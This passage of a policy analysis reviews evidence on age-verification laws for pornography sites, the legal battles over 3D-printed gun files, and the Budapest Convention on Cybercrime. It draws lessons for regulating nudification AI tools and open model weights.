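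Most states closely followed Louisiana's wording, but their laws took effect on different dates, such as May 2023 in Utah and July 2024 in Kansas. Researchers can therefore compare people in a state where the law has just taken effect with people in states that have no such law yet. This is called a natural experiment because the staggered dates partly substitute for the random assignment used in a laboratory.

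The largest sites responded differently to these laws. Pornhub, whose parent company is Canadian, introduced age checks in Louisiana but blocked all users, including adults, in nearly all the other states with such laws. XVideos and XNXX, which share a Czech owner, carried on as before. Louisiana can seek penalties of up to $5,000 a day, but it would have to collect them from a company in the Czech Republic. In most of these states, the measured changes in behaviour are therefore responses to a popular site blocking users by location, rather than to one asking for identification.

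### Building an artificial Louisiana

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) studied Google searches for Pornhub, XVideos, "porn" and "VPN". A VPN, or virtual private network, sends a user's internet traffic through a computer elsewhere, so websites detect that computer's location instead of the user's.

The synthetic control method estimates what would have happened to searches in Louisiana without its law, using a weighted average of several states that had no such law. Comparing Louisiana only with its own past could be misleading because searches also change for unrelated reasons, and comparing it with one other state could be misleading because no state behaves exactly like Louisiana. Researchers choose the weights so that the average matches Louisiana's searches as closely as possible in the year before the law. For Pornhub searches,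 the average was about 31% Alabama, 16% Oklahoma, 15% Maryland, 15% Illinois and 13% Delaware, plus small shares of other states. The law's estimated effect is the difference between Louisiana's searches and the weighted average after the law.

Lang and colleagues studied all the states together using a related method, which estimates patterns shared between states and how strongly each state follows them. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards, but they later reduced the number of search terms and dropped one planned check.

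The table gives their estimates for roughly the first three months. Google scores searches for each term from 0 to 100, where 100 is that term's busiest week.

| Search term | Percentage change | Average change in points | 95% confidence interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% | −33.8 | −35.0 to −32.6 |
| XVideos | +48.1% | +27.9 | +26.8 to +30.4 |
| VPN | +23.6% | +13.3 | +10.0 to +16.7 |
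| porn | +4.3% | +3.5 | +2.8 to +4.6 |

The VPN estimate is the least certain of the three large ones. Lang and colleagues repeated the analysis in 800 ways for each term. The direction of the result held in at least 98% of the runs for Pornhub and XVideos, but in only 81% for VPNs. All the exceptions came from runs that measured the change from the day a law passed instead of the day it took effect. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026), reports the same percentages.

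The 48% rise for XVideos offsets only part of the 51% fall for Pornhub, because Pornhub started with about three times as many searches. If Pornhub started with 300 searches and XVideos with 100, Pornhub would lose 153 and XVideos would gain 48, so the total would fall by 105, or about a quarter.

In Louisiana, where Pornhub stayed open with an age check that largely preserved anonymity, searches for the site fell by about 35 points, close to the average for all the states. But VPN searches rose by only about 5 points, and the rise faded quickly. An age check may deter about as many people as a block does, while giving them less reason to disguise their location. This evidence comes from only one state, though, and its law was the first.

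### What searches cannot show

Searches are an imperfect measure of visits, because people can reach a site through a bookmark, or search for it and find that it has blocked them. Lang and colleagues found that worldwide searches closely followed estimated traffic to Pornhub (a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match) and XVideos (0.81). This supports using searches to estimate visits, but it does not prove that the relationship holds within one state just after its law changes.

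Google's figures also do not separate adults from minors, so they cannot show whether the laws protected children. Because Google places people by their apparent location, a Texan who uses a VPN to appear in Illinois drops out of the Texas figures and can be mistaken for someone who has stopped using Pornhub.

VPN searches are an equally poor measure of VPN use, since people who have installed one have little reason to search again. Ford (2025) found in *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws* that VPN searches jumped by about 47% in the week of a block and stayed higher for about 20 weeks. Ford, an economist at a think tank and a critic of the laws, attributes the later decline partly to people having found a way round the block, but some may have lost interest. Searches for "free porn" rose by about 30% and stayed about 25% higher, which suggests a more lasting move to other sites.

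### Following people's browsing

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided the location problem by using browsing records from about 555,000 computers, phones and tablets whose owners had let Comscore, a market research company, install tracking software. The software records visits made through a VPN, and Comscore knows where the household is even when it appears to be elsewhere. The study compared devices in 15 states before and after the restrictions with devices in states that did not yet have them.

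For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites, the study estimated the following.

| What happened after the restrictions | Hours |
|---|---|
| Continued on sites that ignored the laws | 50 |
| Continued on restricted sites, mostly through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the laws | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

Time spent on all adult sites, including smaller ones, fell by about 8% (roughly 5% to 11%, given the study's margin of error). There was no sign that users moved to sites outside the top 25.

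The search study by Lang and colleagues concluded that people mainly switched to sites without checks, whereas Brown and colleagues' browsing study found that VPNs preserved about three times as many hours on adult sites as switching did. The browsing study is more convincing on this point because it still tracked people after they disguised their location. Searches for two sites fell by about a quarter in the search study, but time spent on all adult sites fell by only 8% in the browsing study. Some of the missing searches probably came from people using VPNs.

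The browsing study inferred VPN use by counting all remaining time on restricted sites, including any time spent by people who had passed an age check. This probably makes little difference, because Pornhub accounted for most of the time on these sites and had closed completely in every state studied except Louisiana. The mix of devices is a bigger concern, because 87% were desktop or laptop computers, while Pornhub reports that about 92% of its American visits come from mobile devices. The data also exclude private browsing windows. The 50/30/10/10 split is therefore only a rough guide to how Americans in general behave.

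The panel included only adults, and the indirect evidence about minors is contradictory. People aged 18 to 24 reduced their use less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. If teenagers behave like young adults, the laws may have had little effect on them. But use of home computers fell more in households with children, which could mean that some children stopped.

### Britain after July 2025

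The UK's Online Safety Act has required age checks on pornography sites nationwide since 25 July 2025, so users can't avoid them by appearing to be in another part of the country. Pornhub later said its UK visitors had fallen by 77%, according to the BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in*. Ofcom reported that visits to all pornography sites had fallen by almost a third in three months. Both figures may overstate the decline, because UK users with VPNs can appear to be in other countries.

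Some of the lost visitors went elsewhere. BetaNews' *Age verification laws are killing web traffic* describes a Washington Post analysis in which some large sites that ignored the rule doubled or tripled their British audience in a year. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found that ten of 17 sites without checks gained visitors, by between 8% and 365%, but average traffic to the group stayed broadly stable. The largest percentage increases were at sites that had started with very few visitors.

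Britain also has some direct evidence about children. Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) tracked the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 between October 2025 and March 2026. About 8% visited a pornography site in a month, and half of those visited only sites with age checks. A visit counted even if the child saw only a request to prove their age, and 87% of visits lasted less than 30 seconds. Many of these children were probably trying one site after another.

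Five children visited pornography sites both in this study and in an earlier one, conducted before Pornhub introduced age checks in Britain. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but four of them visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy visited only Pornhub in the first study and 25 sites in the second. Five children are far too few for a reliable estimate, but their behaviour fits the pattern among American adults of looking for sites without checks.

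British children seem less inclined to use VPNs to get around age checks. In an Ofcom survey described in PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*, a quarter of those aged 11 to 17 said they had used a VPN in the previous six months, but only 5% of children said they had bypassed an age check. Ofcom warns that children may under-report this.

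Many more sites obey the law in Britain than in the American states. By July 2026, the ten most popular pornography sites in the UK all had age checks. Ofcom had investigated the providers of 88 adult services, 73% of which had introduced checks or blocked British users. It had fined seven providers up to £1.35 million each. Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please* looked for 30 commercial age-check systems on websites visited from Texas and Georgia in August 2025, and found one on fewer than 15% of the sites that labelled themselves as adult. The true figure may be higher because some checks appear only after a user logs in, but the difference from Britain's leading sites is still large.

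Ofcom found that the number of top 100 sites with age checks had fallen steadily since January 2026, as sites without checks became more popular. A regulator that persuades the biggest sites to comply therefore has to keep pursuing the sites that replace them.

### Changing provider or disguising location

If every American state had the same age-verification law, a Texan would gain nothing by appearing to be in Illinois, but could still appear to be in a country without age checks. A uniform law would therefore prevent only some of the 30 hours of VPN use in the browsing study. Britain already has a national rule, and The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks* reported a surge in the use of software to bypass it.

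Common wording would do even less about the 60 hours that people spent on sites that ignored the laws. XVideos was already subject to much the same rule in each of these states. Its users in Texas were taking advantage of the state's failure to enforce its own law, not of a difference between Texan and Illinois law. A national law might help if it came with a stronger enforcer, but a state could also achieve something by suing, as Florida has done with XVideos and XNXX.

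Search engines could help too. Ofcom found in May 2026 that a third of first-page Google results for general pornography searches led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British users. Google and Bing have agreed to work with Ofcom on the problem.

Users can switch between these two ways of avoiding the laws. If XVideos introduced checks, some of its users would probably turn to VPNs, and if VPNs stopped working, some Pornhub users would move to a site without checks. Blocking only one way would therefore reduce viewing by less than the table suggests.

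A site can remove the advantage of disguising one's location by checking every user's age, wherever they seem to be. Georgia Tech's researchers found age-check systems on more than 500 websites they visited from New York, which had no age-verification law. Most of these sites appeared to be covered by other states' laws, so their owners had apparently chosen to check New Yorkers too. Pornhub's owner prefers checks on the user's phone or computer, which would work even through a VPN but would not stop people from moving to sites that ignored the result.

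### What carries over to AI

As with a pornography site, the company behind a hosted AI service can geoblock a territory, its users can disguise their location, and competitors can ignore the law. When a nudification service withdraws from Australia, or Civitai blocks British visitors, recorded local visits may therefore fall much more than use does. To estimate the change in use, a regulator would also need to measure traffic to competing services, and preferably follow a panel of users.

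The American percentages do not apply to AI services. Large pornography sites are free and offer similar material, so users can easily switch between them. An AI service may require a paid account, which can reveal a customer's real country, and a user may not find another model that works as well. Users also face different legal risks, since the age-verification laws penalise websites and not viewers, while someone who makes a fake nude without consent may be committing a crime.

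A Pornhub user meets the block on every visit for as long as the law is in force, whereas someone who wants an open-weight model or an adapter meets a block only when downloading it. Neither search data nor website traffic would show how often they used the file afterwards.

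## Computer files for printing guns: restricting a download in some states

A file for 3D-printing a gun is probably the closest thing to downloadable model weights that American courts have dealt with at length. Anyone with a copy can use it without the publisher's help and send it to others at almost no cost. New Jersey and California forbid supplying these files to unlicensed people within their borders, but Texas, where the best-known publisher, Defense Distributed, is based, does not. Defense Distributed has spent most of the past eleven years in court, first against the federal government and then against New Jersey. No court has finally decided whether its files are protected speech, but judges have said a good deal about how far one state's authority extends into another.

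### The federal order and the 2018 settlement

Defense Distributed began posting gun files in December 2012. In May 2013 it released plans for a single-shot plastic pistol, and within days the State Department ordered it to take them down. By then people had downloaded the plans more than 100,000 times, according to Huang (2022). *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) explains that officials treated the posting as an arms export because foreigners can read a public website.

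The company sued in 2015, arguing that the files were speech and that the order was a prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication, which American courts rarely allow. It also asked for permission to publish while the case continued. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, refused in 2016 without deciding whether the files were speech. The majority reasoned that if the company published and lost, the files would stay online essentially forever, but if it waited and won, it could still publish. A government that wanted to delay the release of model weights could make the same argument. The Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal (Certpool, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*).

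In 2018 the federal government settled with the company and gave it a licence to publish. Nine state attorneys general promptly sued in Washington State, arguing that the State Department had exceeded its powers. A federal judge there temporarily blocked the release nationwide, which no single state's law could have done.

Even that order bound only the parties. In *Defense Distributed v. Grewal* (2020), the Fifth Circuit noted that other people were still posting the company's files, which the company said anyone could find "with a simple Google search".

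### A crime defined by what a file can do

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general, Gurbir Grewal, ordered the company to stop publishing the files for New Jersey residents, citing the state's general laws on nuisance and negligence. The company took the files off its website and for several months mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards instead.

That November the legislature made it a crime to distribute the files, by any means, to an unlicensed person in New Jersey. The law covers digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. Printing a gun or gun part without a licence is also a crime. A 2022 amendment raised the distribution offence from the third degree to the second, according to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*. A second-degree crime in New Jersey normally carries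 five to ten years in prison.

New Jersey's purpose test is unusual because it depends on what the file can do, whereas the British tool offences depend on what someone made a tool for or what it appears to be for. Defense Distributed argued that New Jersey's test was too vague because a file that one programmer can use may be useless to another. The Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers New Jersey, rejected that argument in February 2026. It said that the law covers only a narrow class of digital models, and that a jury can decide, as a question of fact, whether one of them can program a printer to make a gun.

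A capability test works well for gun files because hardly anyone designs a working gun part by accident. It would work almost as well for an adapter trained only to make fake nudes. But a ban on every model that "may be used" to make a fake nude would cover most image generators, including many that nobody intends to ban.

Defense Distributed put its files back online in 2020 with a screening system that refuses anyone without a federal firearms licence who lives in or is visiting New Jersey, and everyone outside the United States. This is slightly stricter than New Jersey's law, which covers only recipients who are in the state. Like geoblocking by model-sharing sites, the screening doesn't stop people elsewhere from passing on copies. A Pennsylvanian who emails the file to a friend in Newark commits a crime, but the police can act only if they find out.

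### Bringing a distant distributor to court

A state's power to forbid an act is separate from its courts' power over a particular person, which is called personal jurisdiction. New Jersey can make it unlawful to send a file from Texas to Newark. To sue the sender in New Jersey, the state must also show that the sender had "minimum contacts" with New Jersey, which roughly means deliberately directing some activity there. The claim must arise from those contacts, and it must be fair to make the sender defend the case there.

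Criminal prosecution is harder still, because a trial generally requires the defendant to be present. The US Constitution obliges states to hand over suspects who have fled from another state, but someone who sent a file to New Jersey from Texas has not fled New Jersey. Texas law allows the governor to surrender such a person but does not require it. New Jersey may therefore be unable to imprison a Texan who stays in Texas if the governor refuses to surrender them.

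The main ruling on jurisdiction over gun files came from a case in which Defense Distributed sued Grewal, rather than the reverse. It sued in Texas, and Grewal objected that a Texas court had no power over him. The trial judge agreed, relying on an earlier case about an Arizona official who had ordered a Texas property firm to stop selling timeshares without an Arizona licence. The appeals court in that case held that the official had not aimed her actions at Texas, because she was regulating only deals that involved Arizona residents or property.

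The Fifth Circuit judges thought Grewal had gone further. His letter opened by mentioning only New Jersey residents, but in it he also told the company to "halt publication" of the files without limiting this to New Jersey, which would have kept them from Texans too. Because the case was at such an early stage, the judges had to resolve doubts in the company's favour. Grewal had also written to the company's internet providers in California and joined the lawsuit in Washington State. Judge Stephen Higginson wrote separately that if Grewal had tried to stop distribution only within New Jersey, the case would have resembled the Arizona one. New Jersey appealed, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as LKB reported in *Supreme Court Denies New Jersey Cert in Defense Distributed v. Grewal*.

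This ruling does not prevent New Jersey from applying its law to a Texas company, but it gives state officials a reason to word their letters carefully. An attorney general who asks an out-of-state site to block local users can probably expect to defend that request in their own state. Asking the site to delete the file for everybody would protect more people, but the attorney general may then have to defend the request in the site's home state.

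The victory did little to help Defense Distributed. In April 2021 the Texas judge transferred the claims against Grewal to New Jersey, and the company did not ask to pause the transfer. A year later a divided Fifth Circuit panel held that the transfer had been wrong, but by then it could only direct the Texas court to ask for the case back. The New Jersey judge refused more than once, and the Third Circuit upheld the refusal after years of dispute over which court should hear the case.

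### California sues in its own courts

California is now testing the more ordinary case, in which a state sues out-of-state distributors in its own courts. On 6 February 2026 it sued two Florida companies and three people who run them over a collection of more than 150 designs for guns and banned accessories. In *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, the California Attorney General seeks $25,000 from each defendant for each time they knowingly distributed gun-printing code to an unlicensed person in California. The Attorney General seeks the same amount for each violation of a law, in force since January 2026, against knowingly or recklessly helping others to make guns unlawfully.

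Much of the complaint is about why a Florida company should have to defend itself in a San Francisco court. An analyst in the city downloaded the files three times from a Californian internet address, and nothing stopped the downloads. California says the defendants took donations from Californians, sold stickers mocking the state's gun laws and offered one design specifically to its residents. It also cites their terms of service, which tell Californian users which state department to complain to.

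These are only allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on them, but they suggest how a more cautious distributor could weaken the state's argument for personal jurisdiction. If a site gave away files, took no money and never mentioned California, the state would have to rely mainly on the downloads. If a site blocked Californians, the state would have very little basis for jurisdiction. The rules on personal jurisdiction therefore give distributors a reason to geoblock, even if the block is easy to get around.

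| Dispute | Who objected to which court | Conduct aimed at the other state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeshares | Arizona official, to a Texas court | Ordered a Texan firm to stop unlicensed deals involving Arizona | No jurisdiction |
| Defense Distributed | New Jersey's attorney general, to a Texas court | Allegedly told a Texan company to stop publishing anywhere | Jurisdiction |
| California's 2026 suit | No ruling yet on the Florida defendants | Allegedly supplied files and goods to Californians | Undecided |

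Other Californian authorities have looked for defendants who are easier to sue in the state. In October, San Diego County sued a company that makes plastic filament for 3D printers, alleging that it marketed the filament to Californians for making illegal guns (Sharp, 2026, *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company*). Because the company sells a physical product in California, it would have more difficulty than a website in denying that it has contacts there.

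### Whether code is speech

If gun files are protected speech, courts may strike down New Jersey's law despite its careful drafting and a cooperative governor. Around 2000, three appeals courts considered whether the First Amendment applies to code. Two cases concerned professors who wanted to publish encryption programs, and the third concerned a website that posted software for unlocking DVDs. All three courts treated at least some code as speech, mainly because programmers read it to learn one another's ideas. These rulings gave rise to the slogan "code is speech", but the court in the DVD case still upheld the restriction because it was directed at what the software did.

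In the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), three judges unanimously held that the First Amendment can cover code but does not cover "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose, use or intent. Otherwise, they reasoned, laws against ransomware would always raise a free-speech problem. A court deciding whether the First Amendment covers particular code must consider the code's technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it communicates.

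The judges never applied this test to the gun files. Defense Distributed had listed file types and asserted that every file had artistic and political value, but it had not explained what the files communicated to anyone or which of them the law covered. The trial judge had offered it a chance to add the missing facts, and it declined. *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (Knapp, 2026) describes the law as upheld, which is true in practice because the law remains in force, but a publisher with a better complaint could still challenge it. Defense Distributed did not pursue its section 230 and Commerce Clause claims on appeal.

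Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", and whether New Jersey's court should have returned the case to Texas. New Jersey at first waived its right to reply. The Court then requested a response, according to the docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), which suggests that at least one justice was interested. The state filed its opposition on 25 November, and the Court has not yet said whether it will take the case.

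Model weights look less like speech than most code does, because a programmer can learn a method by reading source code but not by reading billions of numbers. An essay in Lawfare argues that weights work solely as machine-readable instructions and so fall outside the older rulings. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also conclude that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights. That conclusion seems strongest for an adapter whose only use is to make fake nudes.

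This argument is weaker for a general model. Researchers share weights partly so that others can study them, which is a kind of communication, and under the Third Circuit's test it matters who shares the code and why. A ban could also burden speech that people produce with the model, as xAI argues about Minnesota's nudification law, whether or not the weights themselves are speech. Mark and Scher doubt that weights are speech but still regard limits on releasing open models as a prior restraint.

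### What gun traces show about state borders

No published study appears to have measured whether New Jersey's law reduced the printing of guns. The evidence on ordinary guns crossing state lines is much better. When American police recover a gun from a crime, they can ask the federal firearms bureau to trace its serial number to the shop that first sold it. Knight (2013), in *State Gun Policy and Cross-State Externalities*, used the bureau's 2009 figures to count the traced guns that went from each state to each other state.

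Knight's method comes from research on international trade. For each pair of states, he looked at guns that police found in one state and compared the number traced to the other state with the number traced to sellers in the same state. He then related the result to the distance between the two states and the strictness of their laws. Guns tended to flow from states with weak laws to states with strict ones. For example, guns from Indiana turned up in Illinois (Brown University, 2011). He also found that criminals were more likely to have guns in states whose neighbours had weak laws.

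Distance reduced the flow of guns between states. Knight's online appendix gives coefficients of −0.525 and −0.315 for distance in different versions of the model, so the effect is negative in both, though its size depends on the assumptions. Distance doesn't make a file harder to download. The main concern for Illinois is guns from neighboring Indiana, but a New Jersey resident can download a file from Texas as easily as from Pennsylvania.

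The study covers only one year and only guns that police recovered, submitted for tracing and traced successfully. A trace identifies the first sale but not how the gun moved afterwards, so a gun that its owner took along when moving house counts the same as one from a trafficker. States with weak laws also tend to have more guns to steal, which could explain part of the flow.

More recent figures fit the pattern but don't remove these doubts. Vital City's *New York's Iron Pipeline Problem* reports that the average time between a gun's first sale and its recovery in New York fell from 11.75 years in 2019 to 8.95 in 2022. Investigators often treat a shorter interval as a sign of trafficking, but an average of nearly nine years still leaves plenty of time for a gun to change hands in other ways.

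This kind of study mostly misses guns without serial numbers, known as ghost guns. California's police reported 26 of them in 2015 and an average of more than 11,000 a year from 2021 to 2025, though the California Attorney General's figures for the last two years include machine-gun conversion devices. Most of that rise cannot be attributed to printer files, because for years people built ghost guns mainly from kits of unfinished parts. San Francisco's police recovered hundreds of ghost guns between 2022 and 2025, but only about 40 guns with printed components.

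### Where gun files differ from AI models

Police seize thousands of printed guns a year. An officer who finds an unserialised gun in a car can seize it without knowing which file it came from. A fake nude made with an AI model, however, is itself a file. Its maker can copy and send it as easily as the model, and the police may never learn that either exists.

Printing a gun also takes a printer, plastic and usually some metal parts, so a state can put pressure on the companies that sell them, as San Diego is trying to do. Running an image adapter at home takes only a reasonably powerful computer, which the user may already own for gaming. Hardware controls would do more to restrict the largest open-weight models, since few individuals can run them.

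Restrictions on hosted AI services are mostly easier to enforce than restrictions on gun files. The company keeps control of its model, and it usually has accounts, takes payments and advertises in the states it serves. Those ties give a court far stronger grounds for jurisdiction than a free download does.

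## The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime: what common offences and cooperation achieved

On 4 May 2000 a computer virus began spreading around the world in emails headed "ILOVEYOU". It overloaded company email systems, and CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook* puts the damage at up to $10 billion. Investigators found a suspect in the Philippines, but no court convicted him, mainly because Philippine law had no offence that covered the act.

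Governments, most of them European, were already negotiating a treaty to close gaps of this kind, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. It opened for signature in November 2001 and now has 82 members. Members must outlaw a common set of computer crimes, including making or supplying tools for them, and help one another investigate. They can opt out of some of the parts that matter most for AI. The main study of the Convention's effects found fewer attacks on countries that had brought it into force, except those that limited their cooperation.

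### No crime to charge

The suspect, Onel de Guzman, was a former student at a Philippine computer college. He admitted he might have released the virus by accident but would not say whether he had written it. Investigators tried to charge him under a law on the misuse of passwords and other access devices. The government's chief counsel advised that this law did not mention hacking, and that a hacker's intention "is not to defraud but to destroy files" (Pinsent Masons' *Lack of law for Love Bug case*). In August prosecutors dropped all the charges, saying that some did not apply to hacking and others lacked evidence. A better law therefore might not have guaranteed a conviction.

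The Voice of America broadcast *Philippines / Cyber Law* (Cutler, 2000) reported that an electronic commerce bill had reached the Philippine Congress four years earlier. The president signed an anti-hacking law soon after the attack, but Pinsent Masons' *Love Bug charges dropped* explained that it could not apply to what de Guzman had already done.

Countries with hacking laws and thousands of victims could not easily prosecute de Guzman either, because he was in Manila. Extradition usually requires dual criminality, meaning that the act is a crime in both countries, and the act was not a crime in the Philippines when he allegedly committed it. The gap in Philippine law therefore protected him from American prosecutors as well as Philippine ones. In 2003 the FBI was still preparing charges, and a Philippine official promised to help with extradition if an American court issued a warrant (The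 Philippine Star's *FBI still out to get virus man* (2003)). Despite this willingness to cooperate, de Guzman never stood trial.

Dual criminality can also delay requests for evidence. Nshimiyimana's *Dual criminality in the digital age* points out that electronic evidence is perishable. If two countries spend months discussing whether their offences match, an internet company may have deleted its records by the time they agree.

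### Common offences, police powers and mutual assistance

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) deals with these problems in three ways. (The Council of Europe is an organisation of European states, separate from the EU.)

The convention first requires every member to make it a crime to break into computers, intercept private data, damage data or seriously disrupt a system. Members must also have offences covering hacking tools, computer forgery, computer fraud, child abuse images and large-scale copyright infringement. The official explanatory report says that the rule on damaging data covers viruses, so a country that had applied it could have charged de Guzman. Each legislature writes its own version of these offences, as EU countries do when they implement a directive.

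Members must also give their police certain powers, such as the power to order a company to preserve particular data for up to 90 days while the police apply to see it. These powers apply to any crime with electronic evidence, not only the Convention's own offences, and that could include an offence of supplying an AI tool.

The third part is mutual assistance, the help that one country's authorities give another's. A member can extradite someone for a Convention offence if both countries punish it with a maximum sentence of at least a year in prison. If a member refuses to extradite one of its own nationals, it must refer the case to its own prosecutors when the other country asks. Where assistance requires the act to be a crime in both countries (dual criminality), the two offences don't need the same name or category. Each member also keeps a contact point open 24 hours a day.

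The treaty lets countries secure evidence before they settle whether the conduct is a crime in both. Suppose police in Leeds learn that a server abroad holds records of who uploaded an illegal file. They can ask the other country to have the records preserved for at least 60 days, and it generally may not insist on dual criminality at that stage. It can still raise the issue before it discloses the records, so the two governments can argue about definitions without losing the evidence. The United States strongly supported this rule during the negotiations, according to a National Academies study.

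### Article 6: programs made primarily for crime

Article 6 requires members to criminalise making, selling, importing, distributing or possessing certain hacking programs. The program must be "designed or adapted primarily" for breaking into computers, intercepting data, damaging data or disrupting systems, and the accused must intend someone to use it for one of those crimes.

The drafters argued at length about the purpose test, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report. Some wanted to cover only programs designed exclusively for crime. Others thought this would make the offence almost impossible to prove, presumably because a defendant could always suggest some innocent use. The drafters also rejected covering every program and letting guilt depend only on the accused's intention. They compromised on the word "primarily", which should exclude most programs with both lawful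 and unlawful uses, according to the report. A separate paragraph of the Convention protects authorised security testing.

Scotland's proposed test for nudification tools, "solely or principally", is close to the wording of Article 6, while England's test is broader. Article 6 is more demanding than either British approach to AI tools in one respect, because prosecutors must prove the accused's criminal intent as well as the program's purpose.

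Under the convention's explanatory report, "making available" a hacking tool includes compiling links to it. This is a useful precedent for dealing with gateway sites, which direct people to nudification tools and may themselves fall outside the EU's ban.

Article 6 of the Convention covers tools for only four crimes, all of them attacks on computers or data. It does not cover nudification apps or models adapted to make child abuse images. Members may ban both, but the Convention does not require them to. *Proposals for a Broader Approach of „Misuse of Devices and Programs” Provision* (Dobrinoiu, 2024) recommends extending Article 6 to tools for other offences.

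Prosecutors could sometimes use the Convention's rule on aiding and abetting instead. It would apply to someone who supplies an image generator intending that a customer use it to produce and distribute child abuse images. But prosecutors would normally have to connect the supplier to a customer's crime.

### Article 9: synthetic images of children

Article 9 requires members to criminalise producing child abuse images for online distribution, and offering, distributing, procuring or possessing them. It covers pictures of real children, of people who appear to be children, and "realistic images" of children who may not exist. The explanatory report says that this last category includes entirely computer-generated pictures. It therefore covers realistic AI-generated images, although the article was drafted two decades before AI could produce convincing ones.

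The convention's drafters gave different reasons for banning real and synthetic sexual images of children. An image of a real child records abuse. A synthetic image may not have harmed the child it appears to show, but offenders might use it to persuade other children to take part in abuse, and it may support a subculture that favours abuse. Some governments evidently found the second reason less convincing, because members may opt out of the rules on realistic synthetic images and on images of people who only appear to be children. Members may also opt out of the rules on procuring and possessing any of the material.

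The Convention leaves drawings and cartoons to national law, so it would not remove the difference between the English and Scottish definitions of an abuse image.

### What members have opted out of

A treaty reservation is a formal statement that a country will not accept a particular obligation. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cybercrime*, an official record of the treaty's members, gives the text of each reservation. The reservations of four countries show how much members' obligations can vary.

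| | Opted out of in Article 6 (tools) | Opted out of in Article 9 (child abuse images) |
|---|---|---|
| Andorra | Procuring or possessing tools | Apparent children; realistic images |
| Argentina | Possessing tools | Procuring images; apparent children; realistic images |
| Chile | Everything except supplying passwords and access codes | Apparent children; realistic images |
| Denmark | Nothing | Apparent children; possessing pictures of people aged 15 or over who consented to it |

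Argentina explained that its legal tradition does not punish preparation for a crime, and possessing a tool is a form of preparation. Many lawyers elsewhere object to tool offences for the same reason, so a treaty on AI tools would probably attract similar reservations.

When a country makes a reservation, other members cannot rely on the Convention to guarantee a matching crime there. The country's law may still include that crime, because a government can opt out of an obligation and then pass the law anyway. It can also change its mind, as Argentina did when it withdrew a reservation on possessing abuse images about a month after joining.

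The United States joined with six reservations, listed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Council of Europe Convention on Cybercrime* (2005). It agreed to apply the child pornography rules on people who appear to be minors, and on realistic images of minors, only as far as its Constitution allows. It also reserved the right to carry out its obligations consistent with the division of power between federal and state governments. Australia, also a federation, opted out of some duties to prosecute Australians for acts abroad because its federal parliament has no general power to legislate on fraud, forgery or child abuse images. Joining the treaty therefore did not remove the legal differences within either country.

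Some countries have also limited the rule on preserving evidence. The Convention lets a member refuse to preserve data if it expects dual criminality to fail later, but only for crimes outside the Convention's own list. Austria has said it will refuse in those cases. English police investigating a nudification developer who kept records in Vienna would be relying on an offence outside the list, so they would need a matching Austrian crime even to have the records preserved under this rule. The EU's ban on the tools might not help them, because it relies on administrative fines.

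### Attacks in 106 countries

The Convention's rule on disrupting systems covers distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer with traffic from many other machines until its ordinary users cannot reach it. Hui, Kim and Wang (2017), in *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*, studied whether these attacks became less common in countries where the Convention took effect.

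Hui and colleagues used a sample of attacks on 106 countries over 177 days between 2004 and 2008, in which the attackers had forged the addresses the traffic seemed to come from. The Convention took effect in 23 of the countries during this period. For each country and day, they counted the internet addresses under attack, relative to the number of computers connected to the internet there. They therefore measured where the victims were, not where the attackers were. An attacker might avoid victims in a member country because the police there can ask other members for help tracing the source.

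They compared the change in each country after the Convention took effect there with the change in other countries on the same days. This removes the effects of permanent differences between countries and of worldwide surges in attacks. They also allowed each country its own trend and adjusted for national income, internet use, the quality of government and domestic cybercrime laws.

Bringing the Convention into force reduced attacks by at least 11.8%. In countries that made no reservations, attacks fell by as much as 68.7%, according to a summary by HKUST (2017), the Hong Kong university where Hui works. According to the same summary, the reduction could be 96 victims per country per day.

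Attacks did not fall in countries that made reservations. One reservation, which lets a country refuse to preserve stored data for other countries, was associated with more attacks. Hui and colleagues take this as evidence that attackers care about international cooperation and exploit the lack of it.

I think this result is harder to interpret than the study suggests. The Convention permits that reservation only for crimes outside its own list. Denial-of-service attacks are on the list, so a country that made the reservation still had to preserve evidence of them. The reservation could have mattered in cases that also involved another crime, such as extortion, but few attackers can have known the treaty well enough to rely on that. The countries that made the reservation may have cooperated less in general, or differed from the others in some way that the study did not measure.

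Hui and colleagues also found that attacks rose in countries where the Convention was not in force. The rise was larger in countries with a greater share of their network connections to countries where it was in force. This suggests displacement, with some attackers choosing new victims instead of stopping.

### Whether the Convention caused the fall

The study's appendices contain several further tests. They report results on a logarithmic scale, which convert to roughly these percentages.

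| Comparison | Change in attacks |
|---|---|
| Among the 23 countries where the Convention took effect | −16% |
| Among Council of Europe members only | −13% |
| Countries where it took effect in 2006, against countries where it was not in force | −44% |
| First year in force | −19% |
| Fourth year in force | −67% |

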